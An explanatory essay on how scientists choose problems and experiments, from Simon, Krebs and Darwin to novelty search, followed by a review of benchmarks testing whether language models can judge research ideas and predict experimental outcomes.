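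Schulman next wanted to teach a simulated three-dimensional robot to run. He tried Q-learning, which learns the score Q(s, a) for each action, but decided it didn't suit the task and turned to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to earn more reward. Then researchers at DeepMind used Q-learning to play Atari games, and many people rushed to improve on their method. Schulman stayed with policy gradients, and the algorithms that resulted are now his best known.

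Schulman's goal gave him a reason to reject a fashionable method and to ask questions that other people weren't asking, but it didn't give him a plan. He recommends goals because they lead researchers to different questions, whereas people who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. His goals were years away, but most of the decisions he describes are about which method to try next. His evidence is his own success, and he doesn't compare himself with researchers who chose equally specific goals and failed.

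Some goals last a whole career. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, traces his work on human rationality to a student project in 1935 on public recreation in Milwaukee. Two departments shared a budget, one maintaining playgrounds and the other paying activity leaders. Simon knew from economics that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same benefit, but he noticed that nobody was deciding that way. He asked how people reason when they can't calculate the best answer, and wrote 52 years later that he had never had to find another problem. That question led him to study how people solve puzzles, choose chess moves and make discoveries. Each step grew out of the one before, in a series he didn't foresee in 1935.

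Simon also describes a smaller problem that fits Hamming's picture of a prepared list. In most books, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. Simon knew of such regularities by about 1936 and returned to them now and then. In 1954 he saw that the fractions follow the formula 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the number of times a word occurs. The formula reminded him of ratios he had once seen in a table of integrals, and looking them up led him to a mathematical explanation. He regards this kind of insight as ordinary recognition.

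It is easier to understand how scientists recognize a known pattern than how they sense something nobody has found yet. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi approached this difficulty through a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. If someone knows what she is looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if she doesn't, she can't expect to find it. Polanyi answered that people know more than they can say. Someone can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how, and a scientist can similarly sense that scattered facts belong together before she can state what connects them. As she works, she can also sense that she is getting closer to a solution.

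If this sense of getting closer were accurate, it could serve as a value function. But Polanyi accepted that it can mislead, and memoirs are poor evidence of its accuracy because people remember the hunches that worked.

### What Krebs did next

The biochemist Hans Krebs left a good record of short-range choices. He worked out how the liver turns ammonia into urea and published the result with his student Kurt Henseleit in 1932. The pathway was the first metabolic cycle to be discovered, according to the Cambridge Department of Biochemistry's *Hans Adolf Krebs*. Ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to make citrulline, which takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine. Arginine then splits into urea and ornithine. Because the ornithine comes back, a little of it can produce a lot of urea.

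Kulkarni and Simon (1988), in *The processes of scientific discovery*, used a historian's detailed study of Krebs's work to write KEKADA, a computer program that chooses experiments by rules like those Krebs seems to have followed. The evidence for the rules came from his laboratory notebooks and interviews. They say that the program doesn't capture the full detail of what happened.

The program predicts a range for each experiment's result and treats anything outside that range as a surprise. For example, if it predicts that ornithine and ammonia in liver tissue will produce between 2 and 10 units of urea and they produce 20, it starts studying that result. It generates possible explanations, picks one based on a fixed order of priority and each explanation's record so far, and runs the experiments that go with it. Kulkarni and Simon (1990) describe the main rules in *Experimentation in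 Machine Discovery*. The program changes the apparatus to try to make the effect larger. It tests similar substances to see how general the effect is. It removes one ingredient at a time to find out which ones matter, and if a process has several parts, it examines them separately.

They illustrate the rules with a discovery Krebs made in 1933, after the urea work. The table follows the program, starting from the finding that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue.

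| Experiment | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the conditions to enlarge the effect | No increase | Test other amino acids |
| Other amino acids in kidney tissue | They produce ammonia too | Test whether the reaction uses oxygen, with a cheap amino acid |
| Alanine with oxygen | Fits an oxygen reaction | Collect data on more amino acids |
| Glutamic acid | Less keto acid, a by-product, than predicted | Drop the survey and study glutamic acid |
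| Glutamic acid with arsenite, which blocks some reactions | More ammonia, where the program predicted no change | Study the arsenite effect |
| Related acids | No similar effect | Test whether ammonia is being used up in a side reaction |
| Glutamic acid with ammonia | Glutamine forms | |

Nobody had known that glutamine played any part in metabolism. The program discovered this role without representing glutamine as a goal or comparing one series of experiments with another. It predicts an experiment's result only after choosing the experiment, and it uses the prediction to detect surprises. It therefore looks ahead one experiment at a time and does not use look-ahead to choose experiments. Choosing by priority is close to an index rule. Kulkarni and Simon call the strategy greedy because the program takes up each surprise immediately and abandons its earlier goals.

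By their account, this works because surprises tend to occur where there is more to discover. Researchers can therefore rely partly on surprises, rather than a plan, to decide where to look. The same program also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of common alcohol and the production of electric current by magnetism. Of its 43 rules, 28 are independent of any particular science, and it used 31 in more than one task.

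This is evidence that short-range rules are enough for a discovery of this size. It doesn't prove that Krebs never thought further ahead, since his notebook records experiments and leaves out most of the plans he considered and dropped. Kulkarni and Simon also knew which discoveries the program was supposed to reach. They found that scientists use rules the program lacks, and concluded that in its present form it wouldn't be a good experimental scientist.

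The program also starts late in the research process. In the 1933 case, Kulkarni and Simon gave it the first surprising result and the relevant chemistry, and a user typed in the results of experiments. Krebs, by contrast, had to decide to study metabolism and to use thin slices of living tissue. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *KREBS, Hans Adolf*, he had been an assistant to the biochemist Otto Warburg, who strongly influenced him. The slice technique came from Warburg's laboratory. With it, a single experiment took few resources, so Krebs lost little by following a false lead.

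That may be why the program's tendency to drop its goals doesn't contradict Schulman's view that machine learning researchers abandon projects too often. He writes that the first results from a promising new idea are usually disappointing, and that getting anything from it takes sustained effort. He makes an exception for ideas that are quick to try and could bring a large gain. Krebs's surprises were mostly of this kind, and they came from the investigation he was already doing.

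### How Darwin kept a direction for twenty years

Charles Darwin held to a distant goal for more than twenty years. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied his notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974). Darwin opened his first notebook on the transformation of species in July 1837. His first theory, which he soon gave up, was that simple living particles arise from non-living matter and have a limited lifespan. In September 1838 he read Thomas Malthus on population and saw how competition could select among variations. He wrote a short sketch of his theory of natural selection in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, then spent eight years studying barnacles, and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

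Gruber saw creative work as a set of long-lasting enterprises that a person keeps going together, so that one can progress while another is paused. Darwin worked on geology, barnacles, the breeding of animals and the origin of species. On this view, a scientist uses a goal to decide what to collect as well as to rank the next few experiments. Having the goal also lets her put a project aside for years without losing track of it.

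Some of Darwin's later experiments look like explicit planning. In the 1850s he soaked seeds in salt water to find out whether they would still grow. The result mattered mainly because a critic would ask how the same plant could have reached places separated by sea if each species had arisen only once. Darwin had to think ahead to that stage of the argument and work backwards to the experiment. KEKADA's rules wouldn't have suggested it, because there was no surprising result to follow up.

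But Darwin could do this only after he had a theory to defend. In 1837 he was committed to a question, and his notebooks show that he changed his answer repeatedly. It is harder to say whether his work on barnacles was a planned step. It taught him a great deal about variation and established him as an expert on species. Both helped him later, but they may not have been his reasons for starting.

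### The case against distant goals

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that ambitious goals often make discovery harder. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that steer a robot through a maze. Each network controlled the robot for a fixed time, and the highest-scoring networks became the parents of the next generation. One version scored networks by how close the robot ended to the exit. The other, which they call novelty search, did not use the exit's location and scored networks by how far the robot ended from where earlier robots had ended, measured by the average distance to the nearest of those end points.

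In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods found the exit in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the distance method about 56,000. In a harder maze, which had dead ends very near the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the distance method in 3. Robots that ended in a dead end scored well by distance, so evolution kept producing more of them. The correct route first led away from the exit, so a robot that took it scored worse until it was nearly there.

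In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that the steps leading to a great invention rarely resemble it, so people who measure progress by resemblance to the goal will often reach dead ends. They advise collecting whatever is new and interesting, because nobody can tell which discoveries will lead to something else.

In their maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring present results, and the one based on distance to the goal was a bad guide to future success. That method scores each robot by how near it ended to the exit and never considers a route, so the results don't show that planning would fail. A planner with a map would have solved either maze at once. A value function would have rated the start of the correct route highly even though it leads away from the exit. So the experiment is evidence against using closeness to a goal as a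 substitute for a value function.

Novelty search also had the advantage of a closed maze. A robot can end up in only so many places inside the outer walls, so one that keeps going somewhere new will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened a wall so that robots could wander off indefinitely, both methods nearly always failed. Science is much more like the open maze, since there are endless untried experiments and most aren't worth trying. Stanley and Lehman rely on people's sense of what is interesting to rule those out, so their advice depends on taste and doesn't explain it.

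The Apollo programme is the usual reply to their argument. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon within the decade, and NASA did it in 1969. The engineers compared whole sequences of steps. They could fly one large craft straight to the Moon's surface, assemble a craft in Earth orbit, or leave the main craft in lunar orbit and send down a small lander. In 1962 they chose the lander, largely because it saved enough weight for a single Saturn V rocket to launch everything. Nobody could have seen this advantage by judging the first step alone, because it came from landing only a small craft on the Moon.

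Stanley and Lehman answer that a goal can guide people when it is close enough for the steps to be known, and that by 1961 the Moon was that close. This is reasonable, but it risks calling any goal close once someone has reached it. In 1961 no two spacecraft had met in orbit, and the lander plan required two to do so around the Moon. But the engineers had well-tested physics, which let them calculate the weight of each plan before building anything. Krebs had no comparable theory for the chemistry of the liver, and he could learn more quickly by experimenting on a tissue slice. Whether a detailed plan is worth making depends more on how well the planner can predict the results of later steps than on how far away the goal is.

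### When a scientist's intuition deserves trust

If later results are hard to predict, researchers have to rely more on judgment, so it matters whether that judgment is good. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition has two requirements. The situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

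Experienced nurses meet both requirements when they notice that a newborn is becoming ill before tests confirm it. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events don't, because the cues are weak and the outcomes are noisy. People can be equally confident in either kind of situation, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable. Kahneman and Klein add that one profession can include both kinds of task, so someone may have excellent intuition for one part of her job and none for another.

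Scientists seem to have better conditions for learning to choose experiments than for learning to choose projects. A researcher who chooses an experiment may know within days whether it gave a clear answer. If she runs three a week, she sees about 150 outcomes a year, and many of the cues, such as a missing control or a noisy instrument, mean much the same thing each time. Finding out whether a project was a good choice takes months or years, and someone who starts two a year will have seen only 40 outcomes after twenty years. The field will also have changed by then, so the early cases may no longer apply.

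She also learns little about the projects she turned down, unless someone else does them. Even the feedback she gets can mislead her. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a well-known scientist can make a topic important by choosing it, because other people then start working on it. She will see her judgment confirmed whether or not the topic was the best one available.

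Learning from a supervisor or from published papers gives a student many more cases, much sooner. But it can't make the cues more reliable, and a supervisor whose intuition developed under poor conditions will pass on his mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that AI safety researchers agreed about proposals at roughly the rate of chance before discussing them. Weak cues could explain this, but so could differences in what the researchers valued.

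Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore support trusting an experienced researcher's feeling that an experiment is badly designed, but give much less support to her feeling that a field will matter in ten years. Slow, rare choices like the second are also the ones where she has the least information for an explicit calculation. She can still check parts of her judgment explicitly, for instance by asking what result would make her stop, or by following Steinhardt's rule and testing the part with the highest chance of failure per hour of work. She can do either without knowing how valuable the finished project will be.

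### How predictable is a scientist's best work?

If experience greatly improved scientists' choice of problems, their later papers should on average be better than their earlier ones. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues looked for such patterns by putting each scientist's papers in order of publication and counting the citations each received in its first ten years.

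Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they publish. For someone with 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the most cited. Scientists tend to have their greatest success in the earlier part of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues attribute this to scientists publishing more papers then.

Their model describes the citations of a paper as a product:

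c = Q × p

Here p is a number drawn at random for each paper, from the same distribution for every scientist, and Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career. If one scientist has a Q of 4, another has a Q of 2, and each draws a p of 5, their papers receive 20 and 10 citations. The second scientist can still write the more cited paper if she draws a much larger p, but over many papers the first will usually receive more citations. So a scientist's past papers help predict how well her future papers will do on average, but are very little help in predicting which of them will be the best.

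Q might include taste, but it also includes technical skill, good collaborators, a well-funded laboratory and a famous name. p is random only in that the model can't predict it. A scientist may have known from the start that one of her projects was special, and its success would still count as luck in the model. The finding that her best paper could come at any point in the sequence doesn't rule out such foresight, because good opportunities may also arrive unpredictably.

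The lack of improvement is harder to reconcile with the idea that people keep learning to choose problems throughout their careers. They may learn most of what they can early on, or the feedback may be too slow and noisy to teach them much more. The average could also stay flat because scientists get better at choosing while success gives them less time and freedom to choose. Hamming saw success limit the physicist Walter Brattain, who promised on the day he won the Nobel Prize that it wouldn't affect him, but within weeks could work only on great problems.

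## Testing whether a model can pick the better research idea

Scientists see the outcomes of few projects in a career, but a language model can learn from hundreds of thousands of past cases in a single training run. If research taste is one-step judgment, training on that many cases should make a model good at picking the better idea, and several groups have tested whether it does.

Researchers show a model two ideas and ask which is better. They then count how often its choice matches an existing verdict, such as which paper drew more citations, which proposal experts preferred, or which method performed better in an experiment. The model has to choose from the descriptions alone, without testing either idea.

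Language models often favour whichever idea comes first, so testers ask about each pair twice, once in each order. The strictest rule counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the better idea both times. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%, because it has to be right twice, and a model that always picks the first idea scores zero. A model with a consistent but irrelevant preference, such as for longer titles, still scores about 50%.

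### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues used this strict rule to test Scientific Judge, the model they trained to predict citations. They started with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 20 and 10 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 doesn't. This gave them 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

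During training, the model wrote eight answers for each pair, each with reasoning and a choice, and the training made the correct ones more likely. The model learned a lot from the correct answers when only two of the eight were right, but it learned nothing from a pair when all eight were.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that Tong and colleagues had kept out of this training. A version of Scientific Judge with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) got 82.7% of the pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, got 81.6% right without this training. It scored higher than Scientific Judge in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%, but lower in physics and mathematics.

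Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Accuracy after training also rose with model size, from 61.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% for one with 32 billion. But the smallest model had scored only 5.3% before training, far below a coin flip, almost certainly because it changed its answer when the order of the two options changed. Much of its improvement may have come from learning to ignore the order, and some of the larger models' gains may have too.

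Another weakness of the main test is that Scientific Judge can use information from after a paper was published. Tong and colleagues print its reasoning for one pair that includes a 2015 paper on algorithms that combine quantum and ordinary computers. Scientific Judge correctly picks that paper, but its reasons include facts that nobody could have known in 2015: many laboratories have since implemented the method, and thousands of papers cite it.

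Newer papers give a fairer test. The table shows how the 30-billion-parameter model did on these and on other kinds of verdict.

| Verdict to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
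| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Of the 2025 pairs, 194 contain only papers that appeared after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from. That model's original training data can't have included the papers' later success, yet further training still raised its accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%. Some of the improvement also carries over between fields. Training a version on computer science alone raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields.

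The peer-review result is less impressive than it looks because Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and one pair consists of a theoretical paper on neural networks rated 10 and a rejected paper rated 0. The main citation test also used clear cases, in which the two papers differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count. Researchers usually choose between ideas that are much closer in quality.

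Scientific Judge receives titles and abstracts without the authors' names, but it might still recognize famous researchers' work or favor fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues checked for name recognition with 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, subfield and three-month period, and for topic preference with 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs, so the model must have learned more than names and broad topics.

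Fame still influences some of Scientific Judge's answers. In a pair that includes the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it correctly picks the report, partly for its "brand power". That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it can't help a student choose a project, because none of her options would come with Google's reputation.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes follow-up ideas. Scientific Thinker generated eight ideas for each of 4,000 highly cited papers. The judge compared the eight ideas in pairs, and each idea's reward was its share of wins against the other seven.

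Tong and colleagues gave another 200 papers to Scientific Thinker and to the same model before training, then had three other language models vote on which model's idea would draw more citations. The larger Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of the time. A version trained with a judge that had never learned from citations still won 73.0% of the time. Much of the gain therefore came from training against a language model's preferences, whether or not those preferences reflected citations.

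Scientific Thinker's ideas won 54.2% of comparisons on average against ideas from the three voting models. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 and lost to Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so these figures measure how often language models preferred them when guessing at citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest implementing some of the ideas.

### Judging proposals for AI safety research

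Nobody had carried out the ideas in TASTE either, but its verdicts came from researchers. Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing it with one of the others.

Baig and colleagues included a pair in the final test only if a researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

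Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these verdicts. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so for each proposal they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the researcher who gave the verdict, then compared the two scores. For the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

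The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the verdicts 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues averaged over the two orders rather than requiring the model to be right in both, so guessing scores 50% here. With only 92 pairs, the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models did no better than chance.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points across the models. Part of the failure is therefore a specific bias that developers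 might be able to remove through training.

Baig and colleagues tried several ways of finding verdicts that other researchers would share. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% when they combined discussion with a filter for strong confidence. The filter alone gave 59%, and discussion alone gave 49%. Keeping only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart raised agreement further, to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions.

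These filters make the verdicts more reliable by leaving out most of the hard choices. The 77% estimate applies to cases where someone saw a large difference and felt sure of it. Researchers would agree much less often about two proposals picked at random.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. More experience could settle these disagreements. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which more experience could not settle.

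### Why the two tests disagree

The gap between 82.7% and 60% is even larger than it seems, because Tong and colleagues used the stricter scoring rule. Their special training can't explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 scored almost as high without that training.

A better explanation is that Scientific Judge is given finished work. Abstracts report results, and knowing that a method worked makes it much easier to predict whether people will cite it. In one of the printed examples, the judge picks a paper on training language models partly because of the claim in its abstract that the results match those of OpenAI's o1. Someone choosing a project has no results to read, and someone midway through an investigation, as in a separate Anthropic test, has only a few.

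A small experiment from 2025 came closer to removing this advantage. It used 38 papers on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, ranked by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A language model condensed each abstract to a description of the core idea without results, and other models compared the descriptions in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at recovering the citation ranking, whether or not their instructions mentioned citations. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

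Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results. Its ranking then had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the experiment covered only 38 papers, all on one narrow subject, and no human experts tried the same task. It fits the view that results in the abstract explain much of the high accuracy on citations, but it can't establish how much they explain.

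Citations also partly measure how many people work on a topic, and a model can estimate that from an abstract without knowing whether the idea is good. This helps less on TASTE, because all its proposals concern AI safety. The proposals also came from the same model, after several rounds of selection for quality, so the differences among them may be subtle. A single researcher's opinion is also a less stable target than a count of citations from hundreds of papers.

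The two results are therefore compatible. A one-step judge can learn to predict what a scientific community will take up, at least when it can read the work's results. Neither test shows whether such a judge can tell which untried idea will succeed.

### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

If experts can judge untried ideas well, their opinions should predict the results when someone tries them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Experts had scored all 43 in an earlier study.

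Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from that researcher's chosen topics. The researchers didn't know where their idea came from and couldn't change its central method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

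| | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution and lower afterwards. Their larger drop is statistically significant, but the final gap isn't if each idea counts once. Si and colleagues also found that an idea's scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of its scores afterwards. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting after execution.

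Judging by the reviewers' comments, the cause seems to be that many of them assumed an idea would work when they scored it before execution. Suppose an idea deserves an 8 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, and has a 30% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5, but a reviewer who assumes success gives it an 8. This mistake favours bold ideas over modest ones that are likely to work.

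A reviewer could avoid overrating an idea without planning, by learning how often similar ideas succeed. But she might need to think through the work to notice other problems. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and Si and colleagues replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change their conclusions, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the drop in scores. Reviewers also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs only when they saw the finished experiments.

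This study used a language model that is now old, and all the ideas concerned prompting. Still, the finding is a good reason to be careful with Scientific Thinker, whose ideas have also won votes only before anyone tried them. A judge trained to predict experts' first impressions may also learn to assume, as they do, that an idea will work.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Experimental results are better to learn from, and AI research produces many of them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They counted a method as better if it won on most of the paper's benchmarks, and they required at least three benchmarks. A language model summarized each method and was told to leave out the results.

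They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than GPT-4.1's original training data. The system scored 77%, counting an answer only if it was right with the two ideas presented in either order. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Experts agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The most accurate expert in each topic, chosen after the results were known, scored 60% as a group.

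A gap of seven pairs is small, but the experts' failure to beat chance in their own field is striking. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since few researchers ever see the results of thousands of comparisons, while the model saw 6,000 in training.

In published papers, a new method usually beats the older ones that its inventors compare it with, so a judge could often be right just by picking whichever method looks newer. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly changed when the older method had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more mathematical ideas. Accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a shortcut would have given the wrong answer and 81.3% where it would have given the right one, so the system relies only slightly on such features.

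Their hardest test compared ideas that had never been online, from the same line of work as Si and colleagues' study, with existing methods. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. It is encouraging that the system kept some of its skill on these ideas, but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could be quite a bit higher or lower.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict how much a change, such as a new training schedule, would improve an AI system, rather than just pick the better of two ideas. They checked the predictions against 2,653 experiments they had run on nine systems.

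The main measure was how well the predicted ranking of changes matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.62 when ranking changes to one small language model without past results, and 0.90 when it could read the results of 320 earlier experiments on the same system. Across five systems, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other systems also helped, but less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison.

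Similar past cases aren't always enough to predict whether a change will help. Wang and colleagues considered a variation on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped other systems, so averaging the results of the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018. But this system already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5 predicted a decline of 0.035 without seeing any past results, because its score took account of what the system already had. Project C needed the same kind of score, since improving project A is worth little if someone has already improved it.

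The predictions also led to better choices. Wang and colleagues let the model pick three changes out of sixteen. On average, the best of its three picks fell short of the best available change by 0.0007 with past results and 0.0028 without them, compared with 0.0132 for random picks. Over eight rounds of such choices on the same small language model, starting with past results increased the final improvement by 15.8%.

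But the model predicts only how much each change will gain, not how much researchers would learn from trying it. The budget-aware search for rare molecules did well because it gave up early successes to learn more. Wang and colleagues leave open how to balance immediate gains against learning. All their experiments also give a clear number within one run, and one-step judgment has the best chance of working on experiments of that kind.

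### Whether written reasoning counts as planning

Scientific Judge writes several paragraphs before it answers, but it still makes a one-step judgment, because the reasoning it writes out doesn't trace what would follow from either paper. In the example Tong and colleagues discuss most fully, it compares a new algorithm for training language models with a method for generating training data.

One of the judge's reasons is a prediction that researchers will replace data methods as their training procedures change, whereas core algorithms tend to last. But this prediction is about two kinds of paper in general. The judge doesn't predict who would build on the algorithm, what they would try first, or what they would do if that failed.

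Wang and colleagues' model comes slightly closer to planning because it predicts the result of the next experiment, which is one step of look-ahead. It doesn't evaluate what to do after that result.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence either way, since a model may reach its answer differently from how it explains it, and a network can represent later steps without writing them down. A more informative test is whether a judge needs to write out its reasoning at all. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1 to give only the answer, which scored 77.0%, and another to reason first, which scored 48.0%. The comparison is unfair to the second version because its training examples of reasoning came from GPT-4.1 itself, which was poor at the task and probably reasoned badly. But the first version's score shows that a model can predict these results fairly well without writing out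 any deliberation.

Wang and colleagues separated the effects of thinking and experience more directly. Without past results, Claude Opus 5's ranking score rose from 0.61 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.65 at the highest. With past results, it scored 0.89 at the lowest effort. They also tested 13 models, and the weakest with past results did better than the strongest without them.

On TASTE, extra thinking may matter more. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats, and with 92 pairs the gain could be partly luck. Even a real gain might not come from planning. A model that thinks for longer may read more carefully, and misreading was a common cause of disagreement among the researchers too. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model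 the same amount of time under each of two instructions, one to work through what each proposal would lead to and the other to weigh the proposals as they stand.

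## Testing choices made during a running investigation

During an investigation, a researcher has to think of the next step herself rather than choose between two written ideas, and whether that step is good depends on what she has already tried. Anthropic has tested language models on such choices, using records of its own researchers' work. Several groups have also let AI agents run whole projects, which shows whether a series of reasonable steps produces good research.

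### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how AI is speeding up AI development, describes the test. The test used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as tracing the cause of repeated crashes during training or explaining a model's low benchmark score. From each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher made a choice that led the work off course for a while.

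Anthropic collected 129 of these moments. For each one, it showed a model only the work from before the detour and asked what the model would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether this suggestion or the researcher's actual move was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. If each moment produced one verdict, 64% is about 83 wins out of 129, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

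Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose two equally skilled researchers each choose a good next step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When one chooses badly, her colleague chooses well 80% of the time. If a coin toss settles the cases where both choose badly, the colleague wins 90% of these comparisons without being any better. In reality, researchers are likely to make mistakes at the same moments, so a colleague would probably score below 90%. Anthropic accepts that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the researchers' choices mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

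According to a footnote in the essay, Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This was a check for bias, since a judge that favored Claude's suggestions regardless of quality would have picked them here too. The result also shows that the win rate depends heavily on which moments are tested. If a model won 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% everywhere else, it would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their moves were detours. This is a rough estimate, because the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview and many ordinary moves are neither strong nor poor.

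Hindsight can also make the judge mistake a sensible gamble for an error. The biologist with the surviving cultures was right to repeat the odd result, even though it probably wouldn't lead to anything. A judge who knew that it had failed would see two wasted weeks and might prefer the safe extension. Some of Anthropic's detours were probably sensible gambles too, and on those a cautious model would look better than it is. The judge also knows only what followed the researcher's move, and has to guess what would have followed the model's.

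Still, the judge had evidence from hindsight that the experts in TASTE lacked, since they scored proposals that nobody had carried out. *When AI builds itself* comes from the company that made the models and the judge, so someone outside the company should check the result.

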